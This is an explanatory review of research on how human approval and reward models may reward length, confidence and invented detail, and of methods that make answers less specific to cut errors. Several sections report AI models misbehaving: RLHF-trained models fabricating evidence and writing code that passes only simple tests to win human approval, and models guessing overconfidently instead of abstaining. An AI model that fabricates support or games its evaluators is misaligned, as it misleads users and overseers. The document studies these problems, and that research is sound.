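Developers now commonly ask people for an overall rating or a choice between two answers, so detail matters only as far as it affects that judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined what raises such ratings. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much they valued various qualities in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models responded to the same opening prompt, so their responses could be compared directly.

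Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Increasing length by one standard deviation (a typical difference between responses to the same prompt) was associated with 5.56 more points, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote the response. The association was weaker, at 1.84 points, when people later compared two responses from the same model. People also tended to consider longer responses more factual and informative.

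The researchers also used a closer measure of supporting detail, counting the numbers and capitalised words, such as names, per 100 words of each response. At a given length, a higher count was associated with slightly lower ratings on average (−0.51 points) and had almost no association with how factual a response seemed.

This doesn't rule out a reward for detail. A longer response with the same density contains more names and numbers, so the effect of length may partly be an effect of detail. The estimated weight on density also varied across participants, with a standard deviation of 2.42 points. If these weights follow a bell curve, about two in five participants gave higher ratings to denser responses.

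People's stated values poorly predicted these preferences. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 88.7 out of 100, almost as high as helpfulness. But those who put relatively more importance on factual responses did not give detectably more weight to length or to the density of names and numbers. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as factual, though nobody in the study checked the facts.

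In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked at some point for longer or more detailed responses, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. Both shares are probably too low, because the researchers' automated rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in their ratings.

The models in PRISM date from late 2023, and their median response was 57 words long. More detail may have been useful in such short responses, but it may matter less, or even become a nuisance, in the much longer ones people often receive now.

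The effect of length also varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful one. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Adding length to a reward model whose only other input was the text raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80.

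Both results can be right. Most pairs in HH-RLHF are close in length, so length has little opportunity to affect the choice. People may also have cared more about safety than completeness in conversations about alcohol or pranks, two of the examples in the paper. Each dataset entry includes the earlier conversation, which is the same for both responses. If the character counts include it, the responses themselves differ by a larger percentage than the averages suggest, though still by only a few words.

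### Assertive answers

An answer's tone can also make it seem more accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write as if they were either very knowledgeable or cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked the errors in each response. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate how many errors there really were.

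The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive responses. But they judged cautious responses to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Leaving out doubtful detail therefore improved the responses' accuracy without making them seem more accurate to the crowdworkers.

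In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in responses, and a separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on such ratings may penalize an invented answer less than an honest refusal, much as the benchmark scoring does. However, the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for which a refusal is rarely the right response.

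Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or better responses seemed more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with responses of similar quality. They call this preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness. The models differed in many other ways, so comparing the same model before and after such training would be a stronger test.

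None of this work measured specificity. A response can be assertive without being detailed ("This is certainly true"), and it can give an exact date while saying the date may be wrong.

### Reward models can favour vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models favoured vaguer answers in one kind of comparison. If the models simply copied a human liking for detail, they should have favoured the more specific ones. For the study, GPT-4o rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models scored both versions, and three people compared each pair.

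The reward models preferred the vague versions much more often than people did. In over half of the pairs that tested vagueness, the models' choice differed from most people's. Jargon produced similar disagreement. Three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vagueness more than people did.

This may not contradict the idea that training rewards detail, because the researchers used "vague" to mean that a response made many non-specific claims where the original made a few specific ones. In their example, the specific response states that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, and then begins to explain how. The vague one lists benefits for weight, body composition, health and well-being. A preference for the vague response could be a preference for covering more points rather than for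 avoiding precise ones.

A reward model with this preference could encourage a chatbot to make more claims but make each one less exact. For a false report about a conviction, the reward model might score mentions of an investigation, public criticism and lasting consequences higher than the date of the verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. They tested vagueness mainly on questions about language-processing research and did not vary whether the specific claims were true.

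The results also show how a slight human preference can become a strong one in a reward model. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses had one. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different pairs, and people's preferences for structure in the rewritten pairs were also fairly close to the models'. Across all five features, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

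### Does training on approval make false answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how human ratings affect the trained model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model on a reward model's scores.

In a reading task, Llama 2 7B received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

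A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs to solve coding problems. It received a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task and asked people to judge responses from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

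| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| People's error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong responses approved before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong responses approved after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

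People approved of more responses after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness don't affect the comparison. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, people's judgements after training were less accurate than random guesses between the two answers.

Lack of effort by the readers and students does not seem to explain the result. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

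#### How much of this was invented evidence?

Wen and colleagues read the arguments in the reading task to find out why people accepted them. The model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the fabrications more convincing after RLHF. The earlier ones were sometimes nonsensical or had nothing to do with the answer.

In one example, a model was asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, it argued in general terms that publishers could save money and attract more authors. After RLHF, it gave what looked like quotations with economic figures. One included a researcher's name, the year 2008, and an estimate that open-access publishing would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's economy. The person judging the answer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

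Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that training rewards invented supporting detail. But Wen and colleagues did not count the fabrications, so their results do not show whether training made them more common. The trained model also selected misleading passages from the text, contradicted itself less often and made subtler reasoning errors, any of which could account for part of the rise in approval.

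The fabrication may also have begun before RLHF, when the researchers trained the model to imitate arguments that people wrote for such questions. Imitation alone could lead it to supply evidence, even for a wrong answer. RLHF could then have favoured the more persuasive of these arguments.

#### Problems with the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the study's code that may explain many of its results. They re-ran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. When they switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made the set-up more realistic, the model no longer learned to exploit the reward, but it also learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy instead of teaching it to mislead.

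The programming experiment has problems too. Chandna and colleagues report that the training code cut off about 35% of the prompts, which contain the problem and its tests. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that Wen and colleagues attributed to the reward.

Cut-off text is especially relevant to invented evidence because a model cannot quote the part of a passage it does not receive, and may have to make something up to support its answer. The example about journals may therefore reflect missing information more than human approval.

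Chandna and colleagues did not re-run the other two experiments, so those results are in doubt but not refuted. They say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives a model incentives to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment is poor evidence for it.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If training favours long answers, developers could subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, using the reward

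R = S − λ × n / 100

Here S is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained the model four times at each of three settings. These are the average results without a penalty and with the largest one:

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
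| AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions, and its confidence became less reliable at predicting whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so RLHF alone did not cause the change.

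Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model responds to several connected features of a text. Expressing doubt, for example, makes an answer longer. At the largest length penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, a 20-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.6 points. Unless the caveat raises the reward model's score by at least that much, the language model gets a higher reward by leaving it out, and the answer then sounds more certain.

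Such a shift is hard to detect with the usual tests. Suppose a reward model's score is approximately

S = a × length + b × confidence + other qualities

where the researchers estimate *a* and *b* from a fixed set of responses. A correction that removes the length term makes *a* zero and leaves *b* as it was. On those responses, the correction appears to have worked. But training then changes the responses that the model writes, and the remaining preference for confidence can have more influence on the new ones.

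Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the measurement includes the true quality of every response. Developers can tell the two apart by examining what the model writes after training, provided they also measure the other features that might have changed. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough information to do this.

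The same concern applies to the correction Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed for vagueness and the other features. They added training pairs in which the response that exaggerated one of these features was the worse one. This reduced disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, so its scores don't show whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model would exploit some other feature.

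Lamparth and colleagues did not measure invented detail, but their result suggests that shortening answers might not remove it. An exact date is only a few tokens longer than a year, so a length penalty reduces the reward less for a false date than for a sentence explaining that the date is uncertain. A penalty could therefore produce shorter answers that keep the invented details and lose the caveats. It might equally remove whole claims, including false ones, and the net effect would depend on what the reward model scored most highly.

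Responses that take the user's side also tend to be shorter. The difference was about 125 characters across 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. A length penalty could therefore in principle encourage a model to go along with a user's false premise, but the training experiment found no statistically significant change of this kind.

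### From reward to invented detail

Training can cause invented detail only if the reward scores favour it and the model then produces more of it. The evidence is stronger for the first condition than for the second.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marking favours an exact guess over a vague answer or abstention | Proved |
| Such marking has made trained models guess more | Inferred from how developers choose and compare models |
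| People give longer answers higher ratings | Shown, but the effect ranges from weak to strong |
| People miss more errors in assertive answers | Shown |
| People give an answer a higher rating because of its invented detail | Inferred, apart from individual examples |
| Reward models favour more specific answers | Contradicted where the vaguer answer makes more claims |
| RLHF makes false answers more convincing | Reported in three experiments, one of which reversed after corrections |
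| RLHF makes invented supporting detail more common | Inferred |

The closest evidence for the last link is the political persuasion study, in which a reward model led chatbots to make more claims, a smaller share of which were accurate. But that reward model predicted changes in people's opinions, not which answers they prefer.

Researchers could test the approval explanation directly by training two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with ratings from people who had checked the facts and the other with ratings from people who had not. They would then count the false details in each copy's answers, separately from false core claims. If the explanation is right, the copy trained on ratings from people who had not checked the facts should add more false detail than both the base model and the other copy.

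## Can a model learn to be only as specific as its knowledge allows?

Suppose a model answers "When was Einstein born?" several times. Each answer gives a different day and month, but all give the year 1879. Ellinger and Groh use this example to argue that the model should answer with just the year. Choosing one of the full dates would probably add a false detail, while "I don't know" would leave out the year, which the model gave every time.

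Grading answers only as right or wrong does not encourage a model to be less specific. Early methods for producing less specific answers combine or edit answers the model has already written. The most recent method trains the model to choose a suitable level of detail itself.

### Combining several answers

For *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so these answers gave the right year but the wrong day and month.

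They needed a test that would count "1958" as correct. They took 12,452 questions with one exact answer each, and had a language model add vaguer correct answers using descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the birthplace of a woman named Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. A response is accurate if it matches any answer on the list, and its informativeness is

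exp(−λ(i − 1))

where *i* is the position of the matching answer, counting from the most specific, and λ sets how quickly vaguer answers lose value. A response that matches nothing scores 0.

Their method, decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), has the model answer a question several times at a setting that makes its answers vary. A language model then writes the most informative answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. DRAG would reduce the three dates for Bils to "1958".

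Answering normally, the smaller of two PaLM 2 models was wrong about half the time. DRAG reduced this to between 35% and 37%, and so did telling the model that it could say "I don't know". But when given that option, the model abstained on about 20% of questions. With DRAG, it abstained on 7% and gave a correct but vaguer answer on about 20%. DRAG also stayed accurate on obscure subjects, which suggests that models often know something about them, but less precisely.

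Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from luck, because vague answers are easier to guess. A model with no information about a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and will often be right.

### Setting a limit on errors

DRAG does not let a user choose how often its answers should be right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, added this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses calibration questions, whose answers are known, to find how large the sets must be. For a new question *X* with the right answer *Y*, the set *C(X)* then satisfies

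P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

If α is 0.1, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds no matter how accurate the model is, if the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The 90% is an average over questions, so a system could reach it while being right about nearly every capital city and far fewer birthdays.

Jiang and colleagues treat a vague claim as a way of expressing such a set. "In the late 2010s" covers several possible years without listing them. Their procedure has five steps:

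1. Llama 3 8B answers the question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and the program counts how many of the 100 match each one.
3. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the answers most similar to it, which produces a series of larger and larger sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent.
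4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes the others.
5. The calibration questions determine what share of the 100 answers the chosen set must cover.

In step 4, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who is unsure. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored answers it recognised as false. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the claims broadened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

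A larger set does not always lead to a truer claim, because the rewriting is imperfect, so the researchers used a more general method called Learn-Then-Test for step 5. It tests each possible setting on the calibration questions and keeps those whose results give strong evidence that the error rate is below a chosen limit. This guarantees that, with high probability, the error rate on new questions will be below that limit.

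The researchers tested this on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, using half of each for calibration. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on both datasets. Telling the model to be less specific worked poorly because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

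The guarantee depends on what counts as correct, and the grader was very lenient. Under its instructions, "Something" is correct when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" is correct when the question asks for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A system could meet any accuracy target by giving answers this vague. The paper reports that a small model outperformed GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% came from stricter marking.

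Jiang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of the rewritten claims to rewrite a claim in one step, and tested it on biographies. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level of confidence. It changed a birthday of 8 May 1994 to "the year 1994", which is sensible, but at a higher confidence level it changed the same birthday to "not a typical or common birthdate". It changed the number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played from 10 to "a positive integer". Rewriting made the biographies more accurate overall, but the guarantee does not extend to them, because the calibration questions came from elsewhere.

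### Editing a long answer claim by claim

A biography may contain 50 claims, some much more certain than others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed a method called selective abstraction that adjusts each claim separately:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century" for a claim about 3 March 1920. It rates these as well.
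4. It keeps the most specific version that is above the threshold, and drops the claim if there is none.
5. It turns the remaining claims into a new text.

The researchers checked 582 of the rewriting steps by hand. In 96.2% of them, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

Raising the threshold removes both errors and detail. The table shows the effect on a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. "Unsupported" claims are those for which an automated fact-checker found no support in Wikipedia.

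| Threshold | Unsupported claims | Information kept | Account of his birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 100% | 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 75 | 38.2% | 68.2% | The 1890s in St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 98 | 16.7% | 17.9% | The 1890s |

Cukor was born in New York City in July 1899, so the edited birth date, "the 1890s", is true, but the false birthplace remained until the highest threshold. Editing claims one at a time can also miss connections between them. At a threshold of 75, the text still claimed that he died on 11 August 1993 at the age of 94, though he died in 1983. A reader could use that date and age to work out that he was born in 1898 or 1899, which largely undoes the edit to his birth date.

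The method can only be as good as the model's confidence ratings. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the same model, the ratings separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.74. This was better than the two alternatives the researchers tested. One used the probabilities of the model's words, and the other used the probability the model gave to a claim being true. The extra steps also increased gpt-oss-120b's average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds in a test on ten biographies.

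Goren and colleagues also offer a way to choose the threshold for a target error rate. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the edited version is correct. They choose a threshold high enough for all but the permitted share of claims. Over 500 trials on each of two datasets, the average error rate was close to the target. Their proof assumes that the calibration claims and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption is doubtful for claims from the same answer, which tend to be right or wrong together. When they calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to the other, the trade-off was worse, but error rates remained broadly in line with the targets.

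### Making a claim vaguer or deleting it

Goren and colleagues compared this approach with the simpler one of deleting every doubtful claim. They used 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. For each approach, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against the amount of information kept, then measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information.

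| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, making vaguer | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, making vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Making claims vaguer was better in all ten comparisons. The area was smaller by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for LongFact.

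The researchers also tested six other methods. The method that performed closest to selective abstraction had the model revise each doubtful claim without first writing a series of vaguer versions. Selective abstraction improved on it by only 7% to 8% on average, so much of the benefit comes from treating claims separately. A version of DRAG for long texts did much worse. At the same level of retained information, its share of unsupported claims was higher by 16 percentage points for biographies and 26 for LongFact.

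The advantage over deletion was smaller in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The system tested there compares each claim with the available evidence, then keeps it, replaces it with one vaguer version or omits it. The test used GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts. The overall score gives 1 point for a supported claim left unchanged, 0.6 for a supported vaguer claim, 0 for an omitted claim and −1 for an unsupported one.

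| | Unedited | Deletion only | Vaguer versions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answers | 11,705 | 10,823 | 11,085 |
| Supported by evidence | 92.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Average score per claim | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.913 |

These figures imply that the system made only about 260 claims vaguer, roughly 2% of the total. About 245 of the 260 seem to have been supported, so even if a vaguer claim were worth only 0.1 points, keeping the 260 would score slightly better than deleting them. But GPT-5.4's answers had few errors to begin with, and deletion alone removed most of those errors.

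Huang and colleagues chose thresholds for the system that kept a cautious estimate of the error rate below 10%. They do not present this as a full conformal guarantee, because they used the same data to compare many thresholds and to check the error rate.

### Training a model to choose

Training could avoid the extra work of editing every answer. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) proposes training a model to accept a required confidence level with each question and to include as much detail as it can at that level. Ellinger and Groh's models receive only the question and must choose the level themselves.

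Ellinger and Groh built the training data from the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, and kept a tenth of the people for testing. A model answered each question 20 times. The training answer gave the most specific date that at least 16 of the answers agreed on, which could be a day, month, year, decade or century. If there was no such agreement, the training answer was usually "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh didn't use the correct answer to make this choice, so the training taught the model to express what it already said consistently rather than new facts.

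They also added between 69 and 85 examples of other kinds, such as who founded a company. For these, they started from correct answers at several levels of detail and chose the most specific one that the model rated as more likely than 20 wrong alternatives, provided the model also did so for the correct answer at every vaguer level.

Their scoring gives 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct date earns

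log(1000 / w) / log(1000 / (1/365))

where *w* is the length in years of the period it names. This gives 0.18 for a century, 0.36 for a decade, 0.54 for a year, 0.73 for a month and 1 for a day. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give an exact date only if it is more than about 77% sure of it.

The table shows average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. For "one fixed level", the researchers shortened every answer to whichever level scored best on the test, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

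| Model | Before training | DRAG | One fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

All four models improved, but it is harder to show that they learned when to be vague. Only Ministral clearly did better than the best fixed level of specificity. The differences for LFM2.5 and Qwen could be due to chance, and Gemma would have scored higher if it had always given just the year. However, the researchers chose the fixed level using the test results, which gave it an advantage.

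The three smaller models also improved on places, while Gemma's score fell slightly. For Ministral and Qwen, DRAG did better than training, though it needs 20 answers to each question.

A further experiment on LFM2.5 showed that the improvement depended on agreement between answers. When the researchers trained the model on its own single answers at their original level of detail, its accuracy on dates fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.9%. Accuracy rose to 58.2% when they trained it on the answers that its 20 attempts agreed on.

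The behaviour also carried over to subjects that were not in the training data. On questions about authors, spouses, owners and music labels, the share of correct answers rose by 11 to 33 percentage points. The trained models were more likely to become vaguer on questions where the original model had been less confident.

But training also led Gemma to answer questions it had previously declined. Ellinger and Groh ranked a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer. By this standard, Gemma's original response was better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of them the trained model answered wrongly where the original had abstained. Training a model to avoid false details can therefore lead it to make more false core claims. They suggest that requiring only 16 of 20 answers to agree may have contributed, but they did not train models with a stricter rule.

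### How much information does a vaguer claim keep?

Comparing a vague answer with an exact one requires judging how much the missing detail was worth. Huang and colleagues give every vaguer claim a value of 0.6, whether it loses a day or a century of precision. Yona and colleagues' formula depends on the number of steps in the list, even though some steps lose more precision than others. Ellinger and Groh base their values on the length of the period, but this works only for dates, so for places they count how many of the cities in their data remain possible.

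Goren and colleagues use a measure that can apply to many kinds of claim. They estimate how many things of the same type a description fits:

I = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(total number)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a value of 0.39 and "born in England" a value of 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information.

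Wikidata is incomplete, so the researchers compared 100 of its values with a person's estimates. The correlation was 0.80, but the average difference was 0.11, about the difference between the values for London and England. These errors may partly cancel out over a long text, but the measure is unreliable for a single claim.

The share of "information kept" also counts false information, so it falls when the method removes an invented award from Cukor's biography, just as it would for a real award. The scores used by Huang and colleagues and by Ellinger and Groh avoid this by giving credit only for correct or supported claims.

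None of these measures accounts for what the reader needs. Someone who asks for the date of a deadline may have little use for the right month alone. The results also depend on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored wrong answers 0 instead of −1, training lowered all four models' scores for places and Qwen's for dates. Their method is therefore worthwhile mainly where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

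### Do readers want the vaguer answer?

People sometimes prefer a precise wrong answer to a vague correct one, which could discourage developers from using these methods. Goren and colleagues compared the usefulness of 100 edited answers with that of the originals. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair without being told which answer was which, and could look up facts on the web. They rated the edited answer more useful in 58 cases, the original in 21, and the two equally useful in the rest.

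For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 cases and the edited version in 3. In many of these cases, both versions were about equally accurate, so the editing had removed detail without correcting much. A threshold can therefore make a strong model less useful even when it helps a weak one.

A person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority of the AI judges on 25. But the judges were told to consider accuracy and could check it, so the test shows which answer is better for an informed reader, not which one an ordinary user would choose.

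Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could also be misused to make a weak system appear trustworthy, and they recommend reporting both a system's accuracy and how much detail it keeps.

### Claims that are false at every level of detail

Making a statement vaguer can raise its probability only up to that of its core claim. In the earlier calculation, removing all three doubtful details would bring the probability back to 30%.

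Removing details from a false accusation doesn't make it true. If a model left the date, the parking lot and the handgun out of the story about Robby Starbuck, the story would still accuse him of shooting a man. The vaguer version could also be harder to disprove, because a reader can look for court records from a particular month but has little to check in a general claim about someone's past.

Selective abstraction can remove such an accusation, but only if the model gives every version of it a low confidence rating, and models are sometimes consistently wrong. In all 20 attempts, Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. After training, its answer changed from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which is less specific but still false. It also said in all 20 attempts that the Kenyan president Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, when he died in Mombasa.

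These methods work best when an answer is roughly right but too exact. The AI Overview that gave the wrong year for James Keene's real sentence could have given the 1990s instead. None of the studies tested false accusations or reported separate results for core claims and supporting details, so it is not known how often these methods would remove an accusation rather than just its details.

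## Does training for honest confidence reduce invented detail?

Right-or-wrong marking gives a model nothing to lose by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

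With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

The effect on supporting detail depends on what the grader checks. Suppose a core claim has a 90% chance of being right. The model could add a date, and there is a 72% chance that both the claim and the date are right. With a penalty of 1:

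- If any falsehood makes the whole answer wrong, adding the date lowers the average score from 0.8 to 0.44.
- If the grader marks each claim separately, adding the date raises the average total from 0.8 to 1.24.
- If the grader checks only the core claim, the date makes no difference.

Most experiments that train models to abstain use short questions and check only the core claim, so the training doesn't directly discourage a model from adding an invented date.

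### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models guess less when they know the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026, they gave four commercial models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, each with the marking rule added. They worded the rule as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. For example, instead of stating a penalty of 3, the rule offered 75% of full credit for abstaining.

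They also tested the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. These are the average scores with a penalty of 1:

| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score, and the check improved it further. When the stated rule set no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining had no benefit, so the check picked the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The check had lowered accuracy under ordinary marking, so stating the rule removes one reason for developers not to use the check.

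The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

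Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their marking scheme also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1958".

### Training with a fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the penalty into training. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which puts the ideal threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model respond to each question several times and then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If abstentions and wrong answers both got −1, a group containing only those two would have no above-average response, and the model would learn nothing from it. Because abstentions get 0, they score above average in such a group,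 and the model learns to abstain.

They trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained without credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
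| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained without credit for abstaining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

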